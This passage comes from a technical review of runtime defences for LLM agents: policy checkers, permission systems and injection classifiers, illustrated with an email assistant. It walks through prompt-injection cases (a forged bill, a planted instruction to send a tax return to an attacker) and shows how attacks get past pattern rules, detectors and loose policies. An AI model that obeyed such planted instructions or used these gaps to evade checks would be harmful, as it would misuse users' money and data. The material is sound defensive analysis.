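To measure the effect on ordinary work, Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools. They ran it in two ways. In the first, they merged each conversation into a single request and left SEAgent's memory component switched off. In the second, they kept the original conversations and switched the memory on, but didn't measure false blocks. Accuracy here is the share of tool calls and arguments that match the correct answer:

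| Tools needed | False blocks, single request | Accuracy without and with SEAgent, single request | Accuracy without and with SEAgent, full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 70.3%, 74.7% | 75.8%, 77.8% |
| Two | 0% | 79.3%, 71.3% | 74.4%, 50.0% |
| Three or more | 5.1% | 63.4%, 67.9% | 66.7%, 77.8% |

The false-block rate is low, with two cases in total. Average accuracy in the full conversations fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which Ji and colleagues call modest, but accuracy on two-tool tasks fell by 24 percentage points.

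Both false blocks occurred when the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid these blocks. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the change could let planted instructions through.

The same rules could cause many more false blocks for the email assistant. One of SEAgent's rules blocks any path from untrusted external content to a tool that takes a moderately or highly sensitive action. The user's mailbox contains text from strangers, and the transfer tool spends her money. If the developer labels them accordingly, SEAgent will block every payment based on an emailed bill, whether genuine or forged, because the path is the same. SEAgent doesn't determine which actions the task needs, although its makers define escalation in those terms.

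A developer could change the rule so that SEAgent asks the user before each payment. The user would then have to notice a false account number herself, which is unreliable if she approves most requests out of habit. Since SEAgent's rules can inspect arguments, a more specific rule could allow transfers to accounts the user has already confirmed. The four rules that Ji and colleagues tested don't do this.

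#### Speed and cost

SEAgent takes only a few thousandths of a second to compare the graph with the rules. Most of the overhead comes from the memory component, which makes extra calls to a language model. In API-Bank's full conversations, this component increased token use by about a third and raised the average time per task from just under 2 seconds to between 3 and 6 seconds. Without it, SEAgent took about as long as the unprotected agent.

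SEAgent's memory component helped in longer tasks with several agents. In tests by Ji and colleagues, SEAgent used 32% fewer tokens on 30 travel tasks and 39% fewer on 30 mortgage tasks. The share of goals achieved rose slightly for travel and from 52.5% to 63.1% for mortgages. These results support clearing and rebuilding the agents' context. They don't show how often access control would interrupt agents that work together, because Ji and colleagues didn't label the simulated tools or enforce any rules in these tests.

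### Privilege Escalation Distance

SEAgent looks for dangerous paths while an agent is working. Dehghantanha proposes measuring them before deployment with a number called Privilege Escalation Distance. The developer draws a graph *G* of the system, with an arrow wherever one stage can influence another. If *U* is the set of untrusted inputs and *Π* the set of privileged actions, the distance is

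PED = min dist(*u*, *π*), for *u* in *U* and *π* in *Π*,

where dist is the number of arrows on the shortest path from *u* to *π*. In the email assistant, an incoming message influences the model, and the model calls the transfer tool, so the distance is two. With a check between the model and the tool, it is three. Dehghantanha interprets a larger distance as more barriers to escalation.

The measure can reveal a short path that a developer has overlooked, such as a new tool that lets a web page trigger a payment. But it counts every stage equally, however well that stage resists an attack. A scanner that misses half of all planted instructions adds as much to the distance as a rule that almost never fails. The distance also depends on how the developer draws the graph. Drawing the model as a separate planner and executor would raise it from two to three without making the assistant safer.

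Dehghantanha recommends reporting the distance for an agent's most critical actions before launch, but gives no measured value for any system. Searches of the literature found no other use of the measure. Dehghantanha also proposes the Out-of-Role Action Rate, which is closer to a count of actual escalations. It is the share of an agent's actions that fall outside a written description of what its role allows, including which arguments it may use. To calculate it for the email assistant, someone would first have to write down which payments the assistant may make.

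## Governance-centric enforcement: rules checked before an action runs

Once a policy specifies which payments the email assistant may make, software can check each payment against it before any money moves. Chhabra and colleagues define governance-centric enforcement as explicit regulation of an agent's actions and decision sequences, either by a policy inside the agent's own loop or by a second agent that supervises it. They give four examples, all from 2024 or early 2025.

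### Allow, block, change or escalate

In a typical design, the model proposes an action, such as a transfer of £60, and the harness holds the call instead of running it. A checker receives the call, the policy and usually a record of the agent's earlier steps. It can respond in four ways:

- allow the call
- block it and return an error, so that the model can try something else
- change it, for example by saving an email as a draft instead of sending it
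- escalate it to a person, who approves or refuses

Checking a tool call before it runs is easier than checking an email. *Progent* points out that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and each call has a tool name and arguments in a fixed format. A checker can determine for certain whether £540 is more than £200, but there may be no definite answer to whether an email contains a planted instruction.

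### A rule for the email assistant

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, followed by conditions and a response. One of their examples asks the user to approve any transfer to someone outside her family. A similar rule for the email assistant would be:

```
rule @check_payee
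trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_payee_confirmed_by_user
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition names a short function that the developer writes in ordinary code. Here, the function looks up the account number in a list of accounts the user has confirmed.

Suppose the assistant proposes to pay £60 to the electricity company, whose account the user confirmed in January. The transfer triggers the rule, but the function finds the account, so the condition is false and the payment goes through. The assistant then proposes to pay £60 to the account on a forged bill. The function doesn't find that account, so AgentSpec pauses the agent and shows the user the transfer. If she refuses, the task ends.

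The list has to contain only accounts the user has confirmed. The assistant has a tool for saving payees, so if saved accounts counted, an attacker could use a forged bill to get their own account onto the list. The £200 limit needs a separate rule because AgentSpec applies a rule only when all its conditions are true. Adding "amount above £200" to the existing rule would let the assistant make small payments to unconfirmed accounts without asking the user.

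More formally, let *u* be the user's request and *τ* the agent's steps so far, including the proposed action. A rule with trigger *η* and conditions *P* takes effect when *η* occurs and

*p*(*u*, *τ*) = true for every *p* in *P*.

Since *τ* includes earlier steps, a condition can depend on what the agent has already done. AgentSpec can run its rules before an action, after a result comes back, and when the agent finishes. A rule can ask the user, stop the agent, run a predefined action, or tell the model about the violation and let it plan a different step. Letting the model replan is the weakest protection against prompt injection, because the model has already read the attacker's text.

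#### How well the rules worked

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 750 risky programming instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. They wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). The paper's headline figure of over 90% is correct only if it leaves out two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw in question. Leaving them out is reasonable, but the exclusion isn't stated in the paper.

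The researchers then acted as the user and reviewed the 333 flagged programs. They judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one warning in six was unnecessary. They reviewed the code more carefully than most users would. Anthropic found that its users approve 93% of requests, which suggests that users would stop fewer dangerous programs in practice.

In a second test, a simulated household robot received hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without AgentSpec, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with AgentSpec it completed none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a driving test, AgentSpec prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios. None of these tests included an attacker who knew the rules and tried to get around them.

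Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the programming agent took 25 seconds on an average task. The checking time excludes the time a user spends on approvals, which is likely to be the main burden of a rule like the one for the email assistant.

### Letting a model apply the policy

Many organisations have policies only in prose, and someone has to turn them into conditions that software can check. Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, gave this job to a second language model. GuardAgent works in four steps:

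1. The developer supplies the rules in plain language, a description of the agent and a few worked examples.
2. When the agent proposes an action or an answer, GuardAgent retrieves the most similar examples. Its model then writes a plan that identifies the user's role, what that role may access and what the agent is about to access.
3. The model turns the plan into a short program, using functions the developer has provided for comparing the two lists.
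4. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, which allows or denies the action and gives a reason.

GuardAgent is early work in this field, but its tests are still useful because they cover users who request data or actions they are not permitted, which most attack benchmarks omit. In one test, a hospital agent answered 316 questions about intensive-care patients for physicians, nurses and administrators. About half the questions required data that the person asking was not allowed to see. The other test had 200 web tasks with invented user profiles and six rules, including one against renting a car without a driving licence.

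With GPT-4 as its model, GuardAgent missed 2.5% of violations in the hospital test and 20% in the web test. It blocked no permitted actions in either. When GPT-4 judged each case directly instead of writing a program, it did almost as well in the hospital test but missed 35% of violations in the web test. One hospital case shows how code can help. A nurse's question required a database that nurses may not use. A model that judged the case directly added that database to the nurse's permissions and wrongly granted the request. GuardAgent's program compared the required databases with the list in the policy and denied the request.

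Putting the access rules in the agent's own instructions worked much worse. The hospital agent, also based on GPT-4, then correctly answered only 3.2% of the questions it should have answered. A separate checker avoids this problem because the agent doesn't also have to interpret the rules while doing its work.

Xiang and colleagues report that GuardAgent never interfered with permitted work. This holds with GPT-4 as its model, but their other figures contradict it for Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1. With Llama 3.3, 92.2% of GuardAgent's refusals in the web test were correct (its precision). It caught 94 of the 100 violations, so it must also have blocked about eight of the 100 permitted actions. The same calculation gives about 14 for Llama 3.1.

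GuardAgent's program gives the same answer every time it runs, but the model may write the wrong program. In the web test, most of GPT-4's misses came from failing to connect a rule about searching for films and music with the user's request. GuardAgent has the model fix a program that crashes, but not one that runs and checks the wrong thing. The extra model calls also make GuardAgent slow. It took about 10 to 45 seconds per case, depending on the model.

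#### Longer policies and sequences of actions

In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) tried to enforce much longer documents, such as the EU's AI Act and the staff handbook of the software company GitLab. GPT-4o first extracts individual policies and translates them into temporal logic, a formal language that can express rules about the order of events, such as that a user must agree before an agent deletes her data. GPT-4o then splits up vague rules, merges duplicates and groups the rules by the action they concern. A person can review and correct them.

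When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules for that kind of action. It searches the agent's history and uses models to answer yes-or-no questions about the current situation, such as whether the user has given consent. A program then checks each rule against these answers. ShieldAgent returns a verdict, a list of violated rules and an explanation.

ShieldAgent can block an action and explain what was wrong with it. It may also suggest a remedy, but the supervised agent has to come up with the corrected action itself. Chhabra and colleagues therefore overstate its abilities somewhat when they say it can repair actions as well as block them.

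Chen and colleagues built a test from 3,110 samples of agents working on six kinds of website. Some attacks planted misleading examples in the agent's memory, and others altered the web pages it visited. ShieldAgent judged 90.4% of the memory cases and 91.7% of the web-page cases correctly, with false-block rates of 5.6% and 4.0%. Chen and colleagues also ran GuardAgent on the test, and it judged 81.4% and 84.8% correctly. ShieldAgent took 31 to 34 seconds per case, about half as long as GuardAgent.

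Chen and colleagues also had ShieldAgent supervise an agent while it worked, giving it feedback at each step. They measured how many of the successfully completed tasks complied with the policy:

| Website | Compliance without ShieldAgent | Compliance with ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Reddit | 45.9% | 60.2% |
| GitLab | 22.8% | 50.7% |
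| Maps | 67.9% | 80.5% |
| Customer records | 36.0% | 55.9% |

ShieldAgent improved compliance on every site, but about half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke a policy. Its accuracy on recorded cases was much higher, but a live task gives it several chances to miss a violation, and the agent may respond badly to correct feedback. The live results are the better guide for anyone considering such a system, though they don't include how many tasks the agent failed to complete because of ShieldAgent.

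### Rules with weights

In AgentSpec, a rule takes effect whenever its conditions are true. ShieldAgent treats a violated rule as evidence against an action, weighted by a value learned from examples. Chen and colleagues chose weights because GPT-4o may extract some rules incorrectly, and treating every rule as absolute would block too many harmless actions. Their results give this some support, since GPT-4o blocked 15% to 18% of safe cases when it checked the rules one at a time and refused any action that appeared to break one.

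ShieldAgent compares the situation in which the action runs with the one in which it doesn't. Each situation gets a score,

exp(Σ *θᵣ*),

where *θᵣ* is the weight of rule *r* and the sum covers every rule that the situation satisfies. Dividing each score by the total of the two gives probabilities *P*(action) and *P*(no action). ShieldAgent allows the action when

*P*(action) − *P*(no action) ≥ *ε*,

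with a threshold *ε* that the developer sets.

Suppose the email assistant has one rule, "pay only confirmed accounts", with a weight of 2, and the threshold is 0. Paying the real electricity company and doing nothing both satisfy the rule, so their probabilities are equal. The difference is 0, which meets the threshold, and ShieldAgent allows the payment. Paying a forged bill breaks the rule, so it scores exp(0) = 1, while doing nothing scores exp(2) ≈ 7.4. The probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76, so ShieldAgent blocks the payment.

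Suppose a second rule, "pay bills by their due date", has a weight of 3, and the forged bill is due today. Paying it scores exp(3) ≈ 20.1 and doing nothing still scores 7.4. The difference is now +0.46, so ShieldAgent allows a payment to an account the user never confirmed. A developer could prevent this by giving the payee rule a much larger weight or by enforcing it separately.

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) had already used weighted rules to check a language model's input and output text. Learned detectors estimate the probability that a text belongs to each of several harmful categories, and another estimates the probability that it is unsafe overall. Rules then connect these estimates. One rule might be that instructions for self-harm count as self-harm, and another that self-harm is unsafe.

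R²-Guard scores every combination of true and false answers to these questions. Each score is the product of the detectors' probabilities and exp(Σ *wᵢ*), where the sum covers the weights of the rules that the combination satisfies. The final probability that the text is unsafe is the total score of the combinations in which it is unsafe, divided by the total score of all combinations.

For example, suppose the self-harm detector returns 0.8, the overall detector returns 0.5, and the rule that self-harm is unsafe has a weight of 2. Only the combination "self-harm but safe" breaks the rule, so its score stays at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while the scores of the other three combinations are multiplied by 7.4. This raises the probability that the text is unsafe from 0.50 to about 0.76. In Kang and Li's example, the probability rose from 0.48 to 0.63.

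The number of combinations doubles with each new category, so Kang and Li also developed a faster version that processes related categories in groups. They compared R²-Guard with eight other guardrails on six collections of safe and unsafe text, and report that it outperformed Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, by 30.2% on one collection and by 59.5% against jailbreaks. These results are also from 2024 and concern harmful text. R²-Guard receives no tool calls, so the results don't indicate whether it would stop the email assistant from paying the wrong account. A later section considers whether R²-Guard belongs under governance-centric enforcement.

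### Permissions that follow the task

A fixed policy has to allow everything the email assistant may ever need to do, including searching the whole mailbox and sending attachments. Those two permissions were enough for the theft of the tax return. *Progent* describes a way to narrow these permissions for each task.

A Progent policy consists of rules that allow or forbid calls to a given tool with given arguments. For example, a policy can allow emails only to the accountant, or transfers of any amount to one account. Progent blocks any call that no rule covers, whereas AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies. If a developer forgets a rule, Progent may therefore block a harmless action, and AgentSpec may allow a dangerous one.

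In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text, and proposes changes as tool results come in. In the 2026 version, an SMT solver (a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together) compares each new policy with the old one. If the new policy only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. If it adds any, it needs approval. The developer can send these requests to a person or have Progent accept or refuse all of them.

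For the electricity bill, the first policy might allow the assistant to search for "electricity", open the results, make a transfer and email the accountant. When the assistant opens the bill, the model that updates the policy proposes limiting transfers to the account number printed on it. This change only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once. The assistant then reads the planted notice, which contains instructions to find the tax return and send it to the attacker. If the notice also deceives the model that updates the policy, that model may propose allowing these actions. The solver classifies this change as an expansion, and a careful approver refuses it.

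On *AgentDojo*, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the policy updates on *AgentDojo* needed approval, but that rate was measured on short test tasks and may not hold for an agent that works all day on varied projects.

Progent guarantees that an agent can't gain permissions without approval, but an attacker may not need new ones. If the electricity bill is forged, the model will change the policy to allow transfers only to the attacker's account. Progent will apply this change automatically, because the first policy already allowed transfers to any account. If the first policy allowed no transfers, adding the payment would count as an expansion and the user would see the account number, but she would also have to approve every genuine bill.

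### Who writes the policy

Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, also from 2026, requires that no part of the policy come from a model. Progent lets a model write the whole policy but restricts changes to it. Both have to deal with rules that may be wrong.

People make such mistakes even in short policies. GuardAgent's web test has a rule that unvaccinated users can't book flights. As printed in the paper, the rule's formal condition requires the user's vaccination status to be "false", so a program that followed it would refuse vaccinated travellers and accept unvaccinated ones. The description beside the condition and the paper's appendix both give the intended meaning.

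*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) states that Progent's guarantees hold only if its policies are correct and complete, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. Progent includes tools that detect badly formed rules and rules with overlapping conditions. The flight rule would pass these checks despite its error, because it is well formed and doesn't conflict with any other rule. A developer could catch the error by testing the policy on a few cases with known answers, such as a vaccinated traveller who wants to book.

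#### When a model writes the rules

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from short descriptions of the risks and, in two of the three tests, a tenth of the cases as examples. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. For the household robot, they stopped 95.56% of the risky cases. The paper also reports a recall of 70.96% for the robot, which is hard to reconcile with the 95.56% because recall normally means the share of risky cases caught. In the driving test, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios, while human-written rules prevented them in all eight.

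Some of the rules o1 wrote were too narrow, and others were too broad. When it had to protect important system files, it sometimes listed only the files in its examples and left similar ones exposed. To prevent damage from spilled liquids, it banned the robot from pouring anything, which stopped the robot from watering a plant. A more precise description of the risk would help with both problems, but writing one takes some of the effort that o1 was supposed to save.

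A model that revises the policy during a task may read the attacker's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver check addresses this risk as long as someone reviews the expansions, but not if the developer has Progent approve them all automatically.

The solver can't check the first policy because there is no earlier one to compare it with. If the model makes that policy too permissive, a later update will count as an expansion only if it permits even more. Progent therefore lets developers add general rules that apply to every task. For the email assistant, one such rule could forbid transfers to unconfirmed accounts, whatever policy the model writes.

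### Rules that match only the surface

The rule for the email assistant is easy to check because a transfer has an account number and an amount. A programming agent's actions are harder to check because it can achieve the same effect in many ways. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching the agent's code for a deletion command. This rule would miss code that uses a different command or assembles the command as it runs. It could also flag a program that only prints the command in an error message.

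AgentSpec's rule against risky websites has a similar limit. It flags code that both requests a page from outside an approved list and outputs text, without checking whether the text comes from that page. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the data would be more accurate, but consider their simpler check sufficient as a first safeguard.

Progent's rules can require an argument to match a text pattern. This works well for email addresses but less well for code, because an agent can write the same action in many ways. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the agent narrower tools. For example, a tool that can only archive messages needs no rule about deletion. If an agent has to run arbitrary code, checks on the code's text work best when combined with limits on what the running program can access, so that a deletion fails however the agent writes it.

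### Attacks within the policy

An in-policy attack succeeds using only actions the policy allows. The forged bill described earlier, payable in three instalments of £180, is one example.

A rule that considers earlier steps can stop part of this attack. AgentSpec's conditions can depend on the agent's previous actions, so a developer could require approval when the total paid to one account exceeds £200. The first £180 would still go to the attacker, but the second payment would bring the total to £360, so the user would have to approve it. If the instalments were due in different months, the rule would need the bank's records, because the agent's history for a single task wouldn't include the earlier payment. ShieldAgent's temporal logic can also express conditions on a sequence of actions, but only if someone has anticipated that sequence.

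Policies that change with the task prevent other in-policy attacks, such as the theft of the tax return, because paying an electricity bill doesn't require sending that document. These policies don't help against an attack that closely resembles the task, such as a forged bill from a supplier the user owes money to. Software can't tell from the bill alone that the account number is false, and the most reliable check may be for the user to compare the number with the one on an earlier bill.

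Some attacks involve no harmful tool call. A planted instruction could make the assistant end its reply with a false telephone number for the bank, which the user might then call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* lists attacks on an agent's text output as a gap in Progent, which checks only tool calls. AgentSpec can run a rule when the agent finishes, but the developer must still write a condition that recognises a dangerous reply, which is much harder than writing a limit on payments.

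### Setting up each agent

Chhabra and colleagues praise GuardAgent's accuracy but, like Wang and colleagues, find that it scales poorly because developers have to prepare functions and examples for each agent. This burden appears moderate in GuardAgent's own tests, where it needed one worked example for the hospital agent and three for the web agent. When the researchers removed both the examples and the prepared functions from the hospital test, GPT-4 wrote its own functions and accuracy fell from 98.7% to 90.8%. An organisation could start with little preparation and improve the results later, unless it needs reliable access control from the first day.

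AgentSpec also requires someone to write rules for each kind of agent, since a rule about pouring liquids doesn't help an agent that writes code. But a few rules can cover many cases. The 25 programming rules covered 750 risky instructions, and a single rule about pouring covered 96 of the robot's 250. ShieldAgent saves developers from writing rules one by one, but it needs policy documents, labelled or simulated examples for learning the weights, and ways to find out the facts each rule depends on.

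Progent requires the fewest changes to the agent because it runs between the agent and its tools and doesn't depend on how the agent plans or which models it uses. It has been integrated with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two common frameworks for building agents. The developer of the email assistant still has to decide which payments always need the user's approval and which Progent's model may permit on its own.

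## Signal-centric enforcement: classifiers that scan inputs and outputs

Chhabra and colleagues use the term signal-centric enforcement for software that scans an agent's inputs and outputs for signals of compromise and blocks whatever it flags, without restricting the agent's internal behaviour. For example, a scanner can flag a hostile message when an email assistant opens it, or a reply the assistant writes that contains a false telephone number for the bank. A rule about payments applies only when the assistant proposes a payment.

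They also label it "non-runtime" enforcement, which is confusing because the scans happen while the agent is running. The label makes sense only as a contrast with policies built into the agent's own loop.

### Score and threshold

A classifier is a model that developers train to sort text, images or videos into categories. It returns a score for how likely an input is to be a violation, and the software blocks any input that scores at or above a threshold the developer sets.

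Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, expresses the miss rate and the false-block rate in terms of a score *s* and a threshold *θ*. The formulas are for a classifier that judges an agent's actions, but they work for text too:

miss rate = Pr[*s* < *θ* | violation]

false-block rate = Pr[*s* ≥ *θ* | no violation].

Suppose a scanner gives a score of 0.7 to the planted notice about electricity prices and 0.6 to a genuine email in which the bank urges the user to confirm her details today. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, 0.65 blocks only the notice, and 0.8 blocks neither. If the attacker rewords the notice so that it scores 0.55, any threshold low enough to catch it will also block the bank's email.

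### Classifiers for harmful content

Three of the four examples that Chhabra and colleagues give look for harmful content in general, not for prompt injection. The oldest is Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023 to check conversations with chatbots. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a language model whose input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the content is unsafe, the codes of the categories it violates. The probability the model assigns to its first word serves as the score.

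The original categories were violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and Inan and colleagues used three-quarters of them for training. The examples included 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide or self-harm.

A developer can replace the categories without retraining the model. To make this possible, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the violated category from a training example's list and changed the example's label to "safe", which taught the model to apply the list it was given. In 2023, Llama Guard matched or outperformed the available moderation tools on two public collections of chatbot prompts. That result is now mainly of historical interest, and it is weak evidence of how well the model would protect the email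 assistant, because none of the six categories covers a transfer to the wrong account.

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to images. Its trained models compare an image with a written policy and return a rating, one of nine harm categories and an explanation. Policies differ between places, and a picture of cannabis may be acceptable where the drug is legal. Helff and colleagues therefore measured how often the model correctly changed its rating to "safe" after they edited the policy to permit a category. A model that rated every image safe would get a perfect score on this measure, so they combined it with the model's accuracy on safe and unsafe images.

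LlavaGuard is designed to clean up image collections and moderate image generators. It would probably miss an attacker's instruction in a screenshot, because a picture of ordinary text contains no violence, nudity or other content that its categories cover.

*SafeWatch* (2024) presents a similar model for video, which also follows written policies and explains its verdicts. Its developers tested it on three subjects missing from their benchmark (child safety, firearms and road accidents) and on reworded or slightly relaxed policies. Like Llama Guard and LlavaGuard, SafeWatch reads a policy, as the governance-centric systems do, but its policy describes content, while a policy in AgentSpec or Progent describes actions.

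The fourth example, *Prompt Injection Detection and Mitigation via AI Multi-Agent NLP Frameworks* (Gosmar and colleagues, 2025), does concern prompt injection. It describes a pipeline in which one agent writes a response and later agents reject it or remove the effects of any injection. The researchers' vulnerability score fell consistently from stage to stage. The pipeline did worst on conflicting instructions and on inputs that mixed legitimate requests with injected ones. Those weaknesses matter for the email assistant, since an attacker can plant an instruction in an otherwise genuine message. Like any check on the reply, the pipeline also acts too late to stop a transfer.

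### Detectors built for injection

Other scanners look specifically for planted instructions. These scanners also check inputs and block what they flag, but Chhabra and colleagues discuss them under prompt injection defences, separately from signal-centric enforcement. They cite Llama Guard there as a model that flags injected inputs, although it wasn't built for that purpose.

#### Fixed patterns and PromptGuard 2

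The simplest detectors search for fixed patterns, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern-matching part of his own open-source tool on 8,276 attacks from three independent collections. It caught about 92% of attacks that openly tried to override the model's instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections. An indirect injection may contain no suspicious phrase, as when an email politely asks any assistant to forward the user's tax return.

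PromptGuard 2, which Meta released in 2025, belongs to a second group, classifiers that developers train on labelled examples of injections. It comes in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The original Llama Guard has 7 billion, so PromptGuard 2 is small enough to scan every tool result with little computation. According to Munirathinam, trained classifiers recognise reworded attacks better than fixed patterns do, but they often flag harmless text about attacks. A computer security newsletter, for example, could easily trigger a false alarm.

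Munirathinam found a similar trade-off in his own tool. He added a detector that compares incoming text with known attacks while allowing for changes in wording. This greatly improved detection on one test set, but it also raised the tool's false-block rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on 339 harmless messages that contained attack-related vocabulary.

#### DataSentinel

DataSentinel, also from 2025, uses a language model's weakness as a test. It builds on known-answer detection, which works in three steps:

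1. The scanner gives a separate model a secret word and tells the model to repeat it.
2. It adds the suspicious email after this instruction.
3. If the model fails to repeat the word, the scanner flags the email, because something in it has probably diverted the model from its task.

A model that resists injection well is a poor choice for this test, since it will repeat the word whatever the email contains. DataSentinel therefore uses a deliberately vulnerable model. Its developers also prepare it for attackers who try to avoid detection, by treating training as a contest:

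min over detectors *D* of max over attacks *A* of error(*D*, *A*).

One side searches for the attack that causes the detector to make the most errors, and the other adjusts the detector to reduce them. The resulting detector should do better against attackers who adapt, but only if the attacks found in training resemble those it later faces.

#### PromptArmor

Most detectors block a whole message or let it through. PromptArmor, another 2025 design, instead uses a separate model to find and remove injected text before the agent reads the message. If an attacker has added an instruction to a genuine bill, the email assistant can still read the amount and pay the bill. A forged bill may contain no instruction to remove, so the assistant would receive it unchanged.

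#### Unfamiliar text

A detector's published accuracy depends on how closely the test resembles the training examples. Munirathinam cites PromptSentinel-X, a classifier with 98.49% accuracy and a 0.5% false-block rate on 465 examples. Its training and test examples came from the same collection, so a developer can't infer much from the result about how well it would work on email from other sources.

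One of Munirathinam's detectors, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, made no errors on a set of artificial documents released with the tool. On 50 new business documents, it caught none of the 30 that contained reworded injections. Combined with two other detectors, it caught 22. Munirathinam reports these failures openly, but he is an independent researcher testing his own tool, and a language model wrote the new documents too.

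### A content classifier on agent attacks

Many developers already use a content classifier with their chatbots, and they might hope that it would also protect an agent. Ray tested this in July 2026 with Llama Guard 3, a later version with 8 billion parameters:

| Test material | Violations flagged | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tool calls that Ray selected and labelled | 85% | 9% |
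| Attacker goals and user tasks from *AgentDojo* | 54% | 10% |

The *AgentDojo* result comes from 35 attacker goals and 97 ordinary user tasks. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 19 of the 35 goals (54%), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 71%. Ray also gave the classifier each goal as a bare instruction, without the email or web page in which *AgentDojo* would hide it. Surrounding text could make an attack harder to notice, or easier if the attacker has to add wording that persuades the agent to comply. The 54% therefore measures how often Llama Guard 3 recognises the attackers' aims as harmful, and is only indirect evidence of how it would perform as an email scanner.

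Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly match violations of an agent's policy. Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them, but "Send this file to the following address" is a normal request from the user and an attack from a stranger. Several of the attacker goals that received low scores contained no clue about who had written them. Ray also cites a 2026 study by Cartagena and Teixeira, which found that safety in text doesn't carry over to tool calls.

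In a second experiment, Ray tested whether it helps a judge to know the source of an instruction. He made 123 pairs of tool calls with the same call and the same wording of the instruction, but in one version the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from an untrusted tool result. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When Ray included the source, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

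This suggests that the classifier needs to know where the suspicious text came from and what the user asked for, and that it must be capable enough to use that information. Siu and colleagues' formal definition of injection implies the same requirement. Adding this context makes the classifier slower and more expensive, and gives it access to more of the user's private data.

### When attacks are rare

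A detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises false alarms on 3% of harmless inputs sounds reliable. Suppose it scans 10,000 tool results, of which 100 contain attacks:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless results | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 387 alerts are real, so the detector's precision is about 23%. It is low because harmless results outnumber attacks 99 to 1, and even a small error rate on the harmless results produces more false alerts than real ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

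Let *c* be the share of attacks the detector catches, *f* its false-block rate and *π* the share of inputs that are attacks. Then

precision = *cπ* / (*cπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

In the example, catching every attack would raise precision only to 25%, while reducing the false-block rate from 3% to 0.9% would raise it to 50%. If attacks were ten times rarer, at one in 1,000, the original detector's precision would fall to about 3%.

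Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, did the same calculation in March 2026 with measured error rates. Ge asked language models whether proposed tool calls were consistent with the user's task, and tested them on 1,081 artificial examples in Chinese and in English translation. The results below exclude malicious plugins, which were harder to detect:

| Judge and language | Attacks caught | False-block rate | Precision if 50% are attacks | Precision if 5% are | Precision if 1% are |
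|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | 93.0% | 3.2% | 96.7% | 60.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 95.4% | 12.3% | 88.6% | 29.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Chinese | 98.2% | 9.7% | 91.0% | 34.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | 91.9% | 1.9% | 98.0% | 71.8% | 32.8% |

The 22.7% in the first row is close to the 23% in the example because the error rates are almost the same. However, Ge's judges compared actions with a task rather than scanning text for signs of injection. A test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless calls can mislead a buyer. In the table, Qwen2.5-14B caught more attacks than GPT-4o-mini, but at 1% prevalence its precision was less than half as high.

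Ge describes 1% as typical of agents in real use, but this is an assumption. The real share probably varies widely. An assistant that reads only messages from colleagues may go months without an attack, while one that reads a public complaints inbox may be attacked every day. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the test examples, which may have made the harmless ones easier for it to recognise.

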